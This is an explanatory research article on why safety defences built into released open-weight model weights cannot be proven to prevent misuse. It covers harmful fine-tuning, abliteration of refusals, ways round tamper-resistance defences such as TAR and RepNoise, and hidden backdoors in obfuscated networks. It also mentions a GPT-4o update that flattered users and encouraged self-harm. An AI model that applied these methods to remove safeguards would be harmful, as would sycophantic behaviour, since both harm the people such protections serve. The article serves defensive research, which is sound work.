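# Why defences built into released model weights cannot prove misuse impossible, and what they assume about attackers

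## What releasing weights gives an attacker, and what a defence can claim

An open-weight model is an AI model whose parameters anyone can download, run and change. Examples include Meta's Llama, DeepSeek's models and Moonshot's Kimi. The developers of the models behind ChatGPT and Claude keep the parameters private and offer access only through a service. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, it can't control what people do with their copies, and some people will remove the safeguards. Researchers have therefore tried to build protection into the parameters so that every copy includes it. How much such protection achieves depends on what its designers assume about the attacker.

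### Weights and the ways to change them

A language model is a long calculation, and its parameters, or weights, are the adjustable numbers in it. A large model has many billions of them. Training adjusts these numbers in small steps to lower the loss, which measures how badly the model's output matches the training examples. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specific set of examples, and anyone with the weights and a suitable computer can do it.

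Adjusting every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adapters, proposed in *LoRA* (2021), reduce this by freezing the original weights and training pairs of thin matrices, whose product is added to each large matrix as a correction. A matrix of 10,000 by 10,000 has 100 million entries, while a pair of thin matrices of rank 8 that corrects it has 160,000. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, the method cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of 10,000 and the memory needed by a factor of three. Attackers can use the same method to fine-tune released weights.

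Developers also fine-tune for safety, including through refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. This changes how the model responds but can leave intact the knowledge it would need to give a harmful answer. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) point out in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that models hold substantial harmful knowledge from their original training. Harmful fine-tuning, which is further training of a released model so that it helps with harmful requests, can therefore succeed by removing the model's tendency to refuse, without teaching it anything new.

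Abliteration removes a model's refusals without any training. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) compared the internal activity of 13 open chat models on harmful and harmless instructions, and found in each model a single direction on which refusal depends. Editing the weights so that the model can no longer produce activity along this direction stops it from refusing and preserves nearly all its other abilities. Software now automates the edit. According to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), it can take a few minutes on a cheap laptop, and Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, lists over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024.

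Companies that run closed models rely heavily on safeguards outside the weights, such as classifiers that read each request and answer and block the dangerous ones. A developer can publish such a filter with an open-weight model, but it is a separate program, and a person who runs the model on their own machine can choose not to start it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, call such tools trivial to disable for anyone with access to the model. The developer also cannot watch for misuse or ban a user, so any remaining protection has to be in the weights.

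The best open-weight models are strong. According to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), the best one on 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the level that Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap is wider for hacking skills. *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings by the research group Epoch AI, put it at six to seven months in October.

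### The defender moves once

The clean checkpoint is the model's weights before the developer adds the defence, and the defended checkpoint is the weights it releases with the defence built in. The developer can test the defended checkpoint for as long as it likes before publishing, but it cannot change copies that people have already downloaded. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the old one. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. OpenAI could stop distributing that model but could not recall the copies.

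The attacker acts after the developer has released the weights, and has the defended checkpoint and quite possibly the paper that describes the defence. Every attacker therefore has the chance to be adaptive, which means knowing the defence and changing the attack to suit it. They choose the data, the method and the length of training. If an attempt ruins the model, they can start again from a fresh copy, and if no known method works, they can wait until someone publishes a better one.

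The same thing in symbols: let $\theta^*$ be the defended checkpoint, $a$ an attack, $B$ the set of attacks that the attacker can afford, and $H$ the harm that the attacked model makes possible. The defender's problem is then

$$\min_{\theta^*} \; \max_{a \in B} \; H\big(a(\theta^*)\big).$$

The maximum is inside the minimum because the attacker picks $a$ after seeing $\theta^*$. A single set of weights therefore has to withstand every attack in $B$.

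The attack budget determines $B$. It consists of the training steps, computing power, data and skill that an attacker is assumed to have. For the largest models, computing power is a real obstacle. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes and that a recommended set-up for serving it lists 64 or more AI chips. Few individuals own that much hardware.

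Skill is a weaker obstacle than it looks, because only one person needs to have it. The Insider's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a Financial Times investigation, reports that the author of an abliteration tool told the newspaper he had removed the refusals from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* (2026) describes a company that offers open-weight models with the guardrails already removed, through a web browser. So a defence that makes an attack ten times as expensive raises the expense for the first person who carries it out, but if that person shares the result, everyone else can download it.

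### A model that complies and a model that is capable

An attacker wants the attacked model to comply, meaning that it tries to do what they ask, and to remain capable, meaning that its output is correct and useful. Compliance alone is easy to get. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's misuse rate as the share of malicious tasks that it accurately completes, so a harmful answer that is wrong does not count. The paper's example of a weak, unguarded model, Qwen2.5-7B, readily answers harmful questions but does little better than guessing on the benchmark's hard biology and cybersecurity questions.

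A defence can therefore deny an attacker either the model's compliance or the dangerous capability itself. Refusal training, and the methods that try to make it harder to undo, deny compliance. Other methods assume the attacker will get compliance and try to remove the capability. For example, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that Moonshot took cyber-related data out of the training material for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model scored 81.0% on the company's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, against 90.5% for a similar version without the measure. That is a modest reduction, and the released model still beat its predecessor. The test also compared the two versions as Moonshot trained them, so it does not show how quickly an attacker could restore the missing skill by fine-tuning. The success of a defence inside the weights depends on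 how quickly that can be done.

### The immunization conditions

Early work on such defences had no agreed definition of success. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (Rosati et al., 2024) proposed one. Its attacker has a harmful dataset $D_{\text{harmful}}$ of prompts and desired answers, and trains the released model on it step by step to lower the loss. The attacker has enough data and may alter the model's architecture or training objective, but lacks the resources to train a comparable model from scratch. A defended model $M^*$ counts as immunized against this attacker if it meets three conditions; a fourth is optional.

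Resistance is the central one. The defender picks a measure of harmfulness $f$, for instance the score from a classifier of toxic text, and a threshold $\phi$ for the most harmfulness that is acceptable. Write $M^*_{\theta[t]}$ for the defended model after $t$ steps of harmful training. Strong resistance means that

$$f\big(M^*_{\theta[t]}, D_{\text{harmful}}\big) \le \phi \quad \text{for every } t,$$

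so that the attacker can go on training for ever and never cross the threshold. Weak resistance means that the inequality holds only up to some number of steps. The defender then tries to push that number beyond what the attacker can pay for. A weakly resistant model will become harmful if somebody trains it for long enough, and its developer is betting that nobody will.

Even strong resistance, which must hold for every $t$, covers only one kind of attack, because $t$ measures only the attack's length. Rosati and colleagues state that their framework covers only supervised fine-tuning, which is training on prompts paired with target answers. It leaves out reinforcement learning and direct edits to the weights. Abliteration is such an edit, so a model could in principle withstand unlimited harmful fine-tuning and still lose its refusals after a few minutes of computation.

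Stability, the second condition, means that the defended model performs about as well as the clean checkpoint on harmless tasks. Without this condition, a defender could simply replace the weights with random numbers, which resist harmful fine-tuning very well. Generalisation is a condition because the defender will not have the attacker's data. A defence built with one sample of harmful examples should hold against a different sample from the same domain. Ideally, it should also hold across domains, so that a model defended with toxic text also resists training on harmful questions and answers.

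Trainability means that honest users can still fine-tune the model for harmless tasks in about the usual number of steps. A defence can protect a model without it, so Rosati and colleagues make it optional, but they expect that people with innocent purposes would then try to remove the defence. Trainability is also the hardest condition to reconcile with resistance, because the honest user and the attacker run the same procedure on the same weights and only their data differ.

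### Measured resistance, cost bounds and impossibility results

Developers and researchers make three different kinds of claim for these defences, and much confusion comes from reading one as another. An invented sentence of the sort that a developer might publish illustrates each. Here is a claim of measured resistance:

> "After 5,000 steps of fine-tuning on harmful questions, at five different learning rates, the released model answered fewer than 4% of our test questions correctly."

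Measured resistance is a defence's result against stated attacks at a stated budget. In the notation above, the developer has computed $H$ for five members of $B$ and found it low. The true maximum may lie elsewhere in $B$, and experience suggests that it usually does. Casper and colleagues observe that papers on new defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, whereas the best result to survive testing by other researchers is several hundred steps. Kuo and colleagues tested defended models on which harmful requests succeeded less than 10% of the time. Using simple, well-known attacks that involve no fine-tuning, they raised the rate to between 16% and 96%, depending on the case. These findings don't make the original measurements false, because those measured resistance to the stated attacks, not the true maximum.

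Five thousand steps may not take an attacker much time or money. Casper and colleagues note that thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

A cost bound replaces the list of tested attacks with a proof about a whole family of them:

> "Anyone who fine-tunes these weights by gradient descent at a learning rate below 0.0001 will need at least 50 times as many steps as they would on the clean checkpoint."

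If the proof is correct, no attack within the family can beat the guarantee, so the strength of the defence's claim depends on which attacks the family includes. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (2025) illustrates this well because its assumptions are explicit. The condition number of a training problem is the ratio of the loss's largest curvature to its smallest. Gradient descent, the standard training method, has to take steps short enough for the direction of largest curvature, so it moves slowly along the direction of smallest curvature. A defence that makes the ratio very large for the harmful task therefore makes training on that task very slow. The paper analyses a linear model, to which the attacker adds one linear layer trained by gradient descent on a squared error.

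An attacker who keeps to those assumptions will struggle, but one who drops gradient descent may not. Newton's method, which corrects for curvature, solves a squared-error problem of this kind in a single step if the arithmetic is precise enough, and Rosati and colleagues name it as a test for any defence that assumes gradient-based training. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) shows that even gradient descent can reduce the loss quickly, despite a large condition number, if the slope near the released weights is steep. It proposes placing those weights on a plateau in addition to making the condition number large.

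Designers of a defence sometimes exclude attacks from consideration because they are expensive. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) studies models in which a small part of the weights is locked, and lets the attacker choose any data, optimiser and training pipeline for the rest. It excludes attacks that delete, bypass or replace the locked part, on the ground that these are much more expensive than ordinary fine-tuning. Even if that is true, a developer still needs to know whether the people who would want to carry out these attacks could afford them.

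An impossibility result has no such boundary around the method:

> "Nobody with less computing power than it takes to train such a model from scratch can get harmful answers out of these weights, by any means."

This is a proof that no attacker of a stated kind can succeed, whatever method they use. It may limit the attacker's resources, as the example does, but it must cover attacks that nobody has thought of yet, and a single success by an attacker of the stated kind would refute it. For weights that anyone can run and change, there is a general argument that no such proof is possible. Rosati and colleagues do suggest that cryptography could offer strong resistance, through weights that nobody can modify without authorisation. The closest schemes that Casper and colleagues discuss tie a model to approved hardware, or encrypt it so that only the developer can prepare its inputs. Casper and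 colleagues do not count either as an open-weight release in the usual sense, because the user can no longer run the full model independently.

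## Why no defence inside the weights can prove misuse impossible

The argument that no defence inside the weights can be proven to make misuse impossible has four steps. First, people who hold the weights can change them to anything, so a defence affects only how much effort it takes to find harmful ones. Second, attackers never need more effort than the easiest other way of getting the same capability. Third, a proof that the effort must be large would have to cover every possible algorithm, and nobody knows how to give one without unproven assumptions. Fourth, tests against particular attacks cannot replace that proof. Some steps are better supported than others, and cryptography is a serious objection to the last two.

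### Any setting of the weights is within reach

Let $\Theta$ be the set of all possible weights for a given architecture, which is the fixed plan of the network: how many layers it has, how large they are and how they connect. The defended checkpoint $\theta^*$ is one point in $\Theta$. Suppose that another point, $\theta_h$, gives a model that does the harmful task. The holder can overwrite every number in the file, so they can get from one to the other with a single addition:

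$$\theta_h = \theta^* + (\theta_h - \theta^*).$$

No choice of $\theta^*$ prevents this. The attacker's only difficulty is that they don't know $\theta_h$, and a defence can only make it harder to find.

The step assumes that $\theta_h$ exists. For most defences it does, because the developer started with a model that had the harmful knowledge and merely refused to share it. If the developer left the dangerous knowledge out of the training data, as O'Brien, Casper and colleagues did in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), the evidence is a twin model with the same architecture, trained on unfiltered data. A very small network may have no harmful setting, because it has too few weights to hold expert knowledge. But that would be equally true without any defence. A network that small would also be of little use to honest experts, and its holder could add layers to it.

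### A plateau multiplies the cost

*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) describes one way a defence might slow an attacker. The released model sits on a nearly flat stretch of the loss on harmful answers, so training makes little progress until it reaches the edge of this plateau, where the loss falls steeply. The paper offers this as a possible mechanism and does not claim that every such defence works this way.

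Consider a plateau in one dimension. Let $w$ be the distance to the edge, $g$ the size of the gradient (the slope of the loss) and $r$ the attacker's learning rate. Each step of gradient descent moves the weight by $r \cdot g$, so the attacker needs about

$$N \approx \frac{w}{r \cdot g}$$

steps to cross. With $w = 2$, $g = 0.001$ and $r = 0.1$, each step covers 0.0001 and the crossing takes 20,000 steps. At one step per second, that is about five and a half hours. A plateau ten times as wide takes 200,000 steps, or a little over two days. The developer can make $N$ exceed any budget that somebody names in advance, but for a finite width and a gradient above zero, $N$ is always finite.

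The estimate also applies only to an attacker who never adjusts anything. A plateau has little curvature to limit the learning rate $r$, so the attacker can take much larger steps. For this reason, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, think simple flattening is unlikely to work as a defence. A tenfold increase in $r$ cancels a tenfold increase in $w$. Adam, a standard optimiser for fine-tuning, also divides each step by a running estimate of the gradient's size, so its steps are roughly $r$ long however gentle the slope. With Adam at a learning rate of 0.001, the first plateau takes about 2,000 steps to cross, and making it flatter hardly slows the attacker.

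If the gradient is exactly zero, the formula gives infinity, and plain gradient descent never moves. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) gives a tiny model with this property. It has two weights, $a$ and $b$, and multiplies its input by $ab$; the target task needs $ab = 1$. At $a = b = 0$, both gradients are zero. But a slight change to the procedure is enough to get training moving. If an attacker first moves both weights to 0.1, gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.5 brings $ab$ to within 1% of the target in eight steps.

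### Other routes put a ceiling on the cost

Attackers can also ignore the released weights. Write $C(\theta^*)$ for the cost of the cheapest way to obtain the harmful capability once the defended checkpoint is public. Then

$$C(\theta^*) \le \min\big(C_{\text{scratch}},\; C_{\text{other}},\; C_{\text{distil}}\big),$$

where the three terms are the costs of training a comparable model from nothing, of adapting a different open model, and of training a new model on the defended one's answers. Once crossing the plateau costs more than the cheapest of these, widening it achieves nothing.

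Even a perfect defence cannot make misuse cost an attacker more than training a model from scratch. For a frontier model that cost is very high, and *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* leaves anyone who could afford it to compute governance, meaning controls on who can obtain large amounts of computing power. Rosati and colleagues, in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control*, exclude attackers who can afford to train from scratch or to distil the model, and they accept that raising training costs would not stop a state that wanted weapons. These assumptions are reasonable for a lone individual, but a theorem that depends on them proves nothing about attackers who break them. An attacker also needs only the harmful skill, not the model's other abilities, so training from scratch may cost them much less than it cost the developer.

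Adapting an undefended open model usually takes far less training than breaking a defended one. In the same paper's tests, the undefended Llama-3.1-8B started at 48% on WMDP-bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to biological weapons. It passed 60% after between 10 and 93 steps of fine-tuning, depending on the learning rate. An attacker satisfied with that score has no reason to fine-tune a defended model of similar ability for thousands of steps. Both papers study only attacks on the released model, but a developer judging what a defence is worth has to consider this route too. At best, a defence protects the abilities that no undefended open model has, and there are fewer of these each time somebody publishes a better undefended model.

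Distillation means training one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. Anyone who runs an open-weight teacher on their own machine can collect as many outputs as the machine can produce, along with the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next word. The teacher may refuse harmful questions, but *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) points out that a safeguarded model's outputs may still help train harmful capabilities into another model. A strong model's answers to ordinary chemistry questions might, for instance, improve a weaker model that no longer refuses harmful requests.

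Unlike the other two routes, distillation can transfer only what the teacher model's outputs reveal, directly or indirectly. If a defence really removed a capability, the student model would have little of it to imitate. Distillation therefore works mainly against defences that keep the capability but make the weights hard to change.

### A proof would have to cover every algorithm

A developer could accept the ceiling and try to prove that nothing much cheaper exists. That would be well worth having. Rosati and colleagues, in *Removing Information Content*, set out what it would require. Their term for a cost bound calculated from some property of the released weights is a certificate. If it concerns a family of attacks $\mathfrak{A}$, it has to hold for the fastest one:

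$$B\big(\gamma(\theta^*)\big) \;\le\; \inf_{A \in \mathfrak{A}} \tau(\theta^*; A).$$

Here $\gamma$ is the property of the weights, $B$ is the bound, and $\tau$ is the number of updates that attack $A$ needs. An unrestricted attacker can choose from a family that contains every algorithm.

A bound that covers only some attack methods can fail when an attacker changes method slightly. Some pairs of matrices in a language model affect its output only through their product. If the attacker multiplies one of them by 32 and divides the other by 32, the model behaves as before, but gradient descent changes its weights at a different speed. Rosati and colleagues tried this on BERT-Tiny, a very small language model, after training it to lose a skill. In one matched pair of runs, rescaling cut the number of training steps needed to recover the skill from 280 to 25. A theorem could correctly bound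 how quickly gradient descent recovers the skill from the released weights and still not cover this attack, which starts from different weights. The bounds in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control* likewise cover only stated kinds of optimiser, and the same paper proves that an attacker can undo a broad class of defences that slow training by adding layers to the model.

Showing that a released model contains nothing about a harmful task does not prove that relearning the task must be slow. The same paper gives a counterexample in which the model multiplies its input, either 1 or −1, by a single weight $a$, and the correct answer is the input itself. The developer releases the model with $a = 0$, so its output is always 0 and carries no information about the answer. Because the model has very little to learn, one gradient step with a learning rate of 1 sets $a = 1$ and makes it perfect.

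It is also hard to say precisely what the proof should prove. For any particular published $\theta^*$, a program that already contains $\theta_h$ and just prints it is a very fast attack. Perhaps nobody knows this program, but it is an algorithm, so the claim that every algorithm takes a long time on these weights is false. Cryptographers deal with a similar problem by drawing a secret key at random and requiring that no efficient algorithm succeed on more than a tiny fraction of keys. A defence would need some comparable randomness in the release.

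The defence would then need a proof that finding harmful weights is hard on average. Checking a candidate is easy, because an attacker can load the weights and test for the harmful skill. So a proof that finding them is hard, in the sense that cryptographers use, would also prove that P differs from NP, meaning that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but slow to find. Proving that P differs from NP would still not be enough, because it concerns the hardest cases of a problem, and a defence needs the typical case to be hard. Theorists have proved some lower bounds without relying on unproven assumptions, but for much narrower problems or for restricted kinds of algorithm.

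### Failed attacks do not add up to a proof

Developers therefore rely on testing instead of proof. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) tests a defence called PATCHER. Averaged over attacks of different lengths, PATCHER reduced the success rate of harmful fine-tuning by between 40.5% and 51.4% on three sets of harmful prompts, compared with ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The advantage held as the attacks grew longer. The paper also tests four categories of adaptive attack, including changes to the training settings and to the loss. On attack length, it concludes only that PATCHER makes it harder to succeed by naively adding steps on a dataset of fixed size.

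A list of failed attacks cannot establish a claim about all attacks, and statistics cannot extend the result to untested ones. Patients in a drug trial can represent a wider population if researchers sample them properly, but the attacks tested on a defence are not sampled from any population. Researchers choose attacks they know about and have the resources to run, while an attacker looks for one that works. Fifty failed attacks are weak evidence that a fifty-first will fail if someone designed it after reading how the defence works.

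The same caution applies when independent testers fail to break a defence. One of the defences that Zloczower and colleagues attacked kept harmfulness low on one model for as long as they trained it. They do not call the defence secure, writing that their longest attack was finite and that they can't say what a longer one would do.

New attacks also make old lists obsolete. After breaking other defences without any fine-tuning, Kuo and colleagues built ART, a defence that simulates abliteration during training. It made attacks less successful in every setting they tried, but no defence they tested reduced harmful answers to the level of an unattacked model.

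### Why this is harder than stopping jailbreaks

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that making a model resist fine-tuning is harder than making it resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards, and that both are harder than the field's earlier problems. In older work on image classifiers, a typical attacker could change each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range. Researchers could then prove, for some classifiers, that no permitted change would alter the answer. These impossibility proofs relied on an exact definition of failure and an exact limit on the attacker. Neither exists for language models, because "harmful" has no formal definition and any text is a permitted prompt.

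An attacker who has the weights can change the model as well as the prompt. A jailbreak is the special case in which the attacker leaves $\theta^*$ unchanged. Attacks on an open-weight model therefore include every jailbreak, so a defence's worst case against them is at least as bad as its worst case against jailbreaks alone. Testing is also harder. Rando and colleagues note that the space of weights often has 1,000 times as many dimensions as the space of inputs, and that the tester has more settings to get wrong. A badly tuned attack fails, which makes the defence look stronger than it is.

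A competent attacker may find the weights easier to search than prompts. Gradient descent works directly on weights because they vary continuously. Gradient methods work poorly on text, which comes in separate words, and Rando and colleagues observe that people still find better jailbreaks than automated searches do.

They also consider two reasons for optimism. The first is that an image classifier has to be right about every picture, while a safe model only has to avoid certain outputs, whatever the context. They answer that the same knowledge has many forms, and that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions. The second is that no trick should draw out dangerous knowledge that the model lacks altogether. This argument applies well to attackers who can only write prompts, but less well to those who can fine-tune, because they can put the missing knowledge into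 the training data.

### What cryptography could and could not do

Cryptographers also have to worry about every algorithm, including ones that nobody has invented, but they can prove that any method of breaking a scheme could be used to solve some problem they assume to be hard, such as factoring very large numbers. As Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) note in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, every construction in cryptography rests on an assumption of this sort. But an assumption that many people have tried and failed to refute is much better support than a list of attacks chosen by the defence's designers. A defence inside the weights that came with such a proof would be a large advance on anything available now, and the argument so far does not rule one out.

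Ordinary encryption doesn't help, because it depends on the honest user having a key that the attacker lacks, and with open weights both download the same file. Obfuscation is more promising. It rewrites a program so that anyone can run it without being able to understand its code. In the ideal version, called a virtual black box, you can learn nothing from the code that you couldn't learn by running the program and reading its outputs. An open-weight model obfuscated in this way would be about as opaque as one behind a company's web service.

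In 2001 Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, proved that no general method can achieve this. The idea is to build a program that gives itself away. It contains two secret random strings, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and does two jobs:

- Given $\alpha$ it returns $\beta$, and given any other string it returns 0.
- Given another program as input, it runs that program on $\alpha$ and reports whether the result is $\beta$.

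A person who can only send queries would have to guess $\alpha$, so they see only zeros and "no". A person who has the code, however scrambled, can feed the program to itself and get "yes", which they would not have learned from queries. The full proof handles complications such as the program being too long to be its own input, and it extends to obfuscators that need only work on a very restricted class of circuits. It does not show that every program resists obfuscation. It might be possible to hide some networks this well, but a developer can't rely on any one method to work for all of them.

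Indistinguishability obfuscation aims only to ensure that, if two programs have the same size and compute the same function, no efficient algorithm can tell their obfuscated versions apart. Cryptanalysts had found attacks on earlier candidate constructions before *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (2020) gave one based on stated hardness assumptions. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that if the technique exists for circuits of logic gates, it also exists for neural networks, because a network can be converted into a circuit, obfuscated and converted back.

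Their main theorem is about attacks, but it is also the best evidence for the cryptographic objection. A dishonest developer who obfuscates a network could plant a backdoor, a hidden way to change the network's answer by slightly altering the input. Under the cryptographic assumptions, no efficient inspector could detect the backdoor, even with the full weights and architecture. So published weights can, in principle, contain a secret that the people who hold them can't feasibly find.

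This definition of obfuscation guarantees, roughly, that an obfuscated model reveals no more than any other program of the same size and behaviour would. It does not guarantee that the model hides everything it has learned but refuses to output, as a defender would like. That would require a separate proof that some program of that size and behaviour keeps the harmful knowledge out of an attacker's reach.

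The overhead of obfuscation is enormous. A circuit that multiplies two 16-bit numbers takes about a thousand logic gates, and a standard model with ten billion weights performs roughly ten billion multiplications for each word it produces, so it needs about ten trillion gates per word before obfuscation adds any. In theory, an obfuscator counts as efficient if its slow-down is polynomial in the size of the circuit, but with ten trillion gates, a polynomial slow-down can still make the model too slow to use. Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical.

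If the scrambled circuit gives attackers no useful gradient, honest users such as hospitals and universities get none either. They could run the model but not fine-tune it or study how it works, and they would have no reliable way to check it for backdoors.

Even if these problems were solved and obfuscation were perfect and added no overhead, the obfuscated model would have to give the same output as the original for every input, so any jailbreak that worked on the original would still work. An attacker could also divide a harmful request into innocent questions, or distil the model's answers into a model of their own. The virtual black box allows these attacks because it lets people send queries.

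A cryptographic proof also could not cover an attacker who switches to another model. The proof would have to show that any successful attack could be used to solve the hard problem it relies on, but someone who fine-tunes a different open model on harmful data succeeds without solving any such problem. Encryption can protect a message because the attacker usually has no other copy of it. Language models, however, learn much of what they know from public text, which other people can also collect and train on.

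## TAR: resistance to the attacks it was trained on

Without a proof, researchers have tried to make harmful fine-tuning harder and to measure how much harder it has become. Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) is a prominent attempt. While building the defence, the developer repeatedly attacks the model and adjusts its weights to make the attacks less effective. TAR's designers first reported that it withstood thousands of steps of fine-tuning. Other researchers then broke both TAR and a related defence, RepNoise, with small changes to the same attacks.

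### Self-destructing models

The aim goes back to *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022), which sought a model that stays useful for its intended tasks but is so hard to adapt to a harmful one that an attacker would rather start from scratch. A developer can work towards this by increasing the data or computing power the attacker needs. The paper presents the idea as one more layer of protection.

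Their method adapts meta-learning, which normally prepares a model to learn new tasks quickly. The defender simulates an attacker's fine-tuning and uses the result to make one task slow to learn. In a small test, a BERT-style language model could still learn to classify people's professions, but attempts to retrain it to identify their gender largely failed. Simpler training, which penalised the unwanted skill without simulating the attacker, did little to make that skill harder to learn.

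Henderson and colleagues describe an attacker who searches a set of methods for the one that works best. They left the more advanced methods to future work, and TAR's later problems came mostly from methods its designers had not simulated.

### How TAR trains against simulated attacks

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, applied the idea to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a modern chat model with eight billion weights. Their main experiments tried to remove expert knowledge of biosecurity, chemical security or cybersecurity. They measured the remaining knowledge using WMDP, the multiple-choice test of weapons-related knowledge, on which guessing scores 25%.

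TAR has two stages. The first trains the model to turn hazardous text into random vectors inside its layers. This stage alone lowers the biosecurity score to 27%, but fine-tuning attacks raise it again, to an average of 59%.

The second stage is meant to make the removal last, and it consists of two loops. In the inner loop, the developer copies the current weights and fine-tunes the copy on hazardous text for 64 steps, as an attacker would. In the outer loop, the developer measures how far the attack got, changes the original weights so that it would get less far, and throws the attacked copy away. After 750 rounds of this, the developer releases the original weights. In symbols, the outer loop looks for the weights $\theta$ that solve

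$$\min_\theta \;\; \lambda_{\text{TR}} \, \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(a(\theta))\big] \;+\; \lambda_{\text{retain}} \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta).$$

Here $\mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}$ is the set of simulated attacks, and $a(\theta)$ is the model after attack $a$. The tamper-resistance loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ is low when the attacked model is still safe. The retain loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$ is low when the unattacked model handles harmless text well and its internal activity on that text stays close to the original model's. The two $\lambda$s are the weights on these losses. For biosecurity, Tamirisa and colleagues set the tamper-resistance weight to four times the retain weight.

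The attack is itself 64 steps of training, so working out exactly how a change in $\theta$ would alter its result takes too much computation. TAR uses a shortcut. Write the attacked weights as $\theta' = \theta + \delta$, where $\delta$ is the distance that the attack moved them, and pretend that $\delta$ would stay the same if $\theta$ changed slightly. Then

$$\nabla_\theta \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\theta') \approx \nabla_{\theta'} \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\theta').$$

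Suppose a model has one weight, equal to 1, and the attack moves it to 3, where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ has a slope of 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, the developer moves the original weight from 1 to 0.95. If the attack again adds 2, the weight ends at 2.95, where the loss is a little lower.

TAR's resistance depends heavily on the choice of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$. Tamirisa and colleagues found that the earlier approach, maximising the attacker's own loss, made that loss explode in the first few steps of an attack, after which the attacker quickly recovered. They maximised entropy instead, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens (words or pieces of words). Llama-3 has 128,256 tokens, so its entropy is highest, at $\ln(128{,}256) \approx 11.76$, when all of them are equally likely. The right token then has a very low probability, so the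 attacker's loss is high.

TAR produces the kind of plateau described in the previous section. In one test, the attacker's loss stayed above 7 for all 1,000 steps. A loss of 7 corresponds to a probability of about 0.1% for the right token. The same attack succeeded in under 20 steps against an older method of removing knowledge. Longer inner loops produced longer and higher plateaus.

For the biosecurity model, $\mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}$ contained six attacks, which combined three choices of training text with two learning rates. All six used the same optimiser and adjusted every weight. TAR lowers the average harm from these six attacks, but the defender's problem, as described in the first section, is to limit the harm from the worst attack that anybody has the resources to run.

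### RepNoise pushes harmful activity towards noise

RepNoise does without simulated attacks. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, argue that ordinary safety training leaves harmful knowledge in the model and only routes around it. They try to remove that knowledge from the activations, which are the numbers a model's layers compute as it processes a text. Their loss has three parts:

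$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RepNoise}} = \ell_{\text{stability}} + \alpha \, \ell_{\text{noise}} - \beta \, \ell_{\text{ascent}}.$$

The first, $\ell_{\text{stability}}$, is the usual loss on harmless text, and minimising it keeps the model useful. $\ell_{\text{ascent}}$ is the loss on harmful answers. Because it has a minus sign, training raises it, which makes the model worse at producing those answers. $\ell_{\text{noise}}$ measures how far the activations on harmful text are from Gaussian noise (random numbers drawn from a bell curve). If a layer's activations were pure noise, they would carry no information about the text for later layers to use in producing an answer.

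The noise term was essential. Rosati and colleagues defended Llama-2-7B-chat, fine-tuned it on harmful questions and answers, and had a classifier score the harmfulness of its replies from 0 to 1. After the strongest attack, which used 10,000 examples and the highest of three learning rates, the undefended model scored 0.73, a model defended without the noise term scored 0.77, and one defended with full RepNoise scored 0.12. RepNoise models scored between 0.08 and 0.13 across all six combinations of learning rate and dataset size.

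The RepNoise paper also gives a theoretical reason to expect this. In a simplified model of training, an attacker is least likely to reach harmful weights when the activations carry the least information about harmful text. The one-weight model in the previous section is a counterexample to the general claim, because it contained no information about its task and still learned it in one step. The paper also states that RepNoise protects against unseen harmful examples only if they come from the same distribution as the ones used to build the defence.

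### What TAR's first tests found

Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR against 28 fine-tuning attacks, most lasting 1,000 steps and some lasting 5,000. The undefended model scored 70.5% on the biosecurity questions. After the attacks, the TAR model averaged 31.3%, while models treated with four other methods of removing the knowledge averaged between 57% and 60%. The TAR model's scores on chemical security and cybersecurity, 27.6% and 29.5%, were also close to what guessing would produce.

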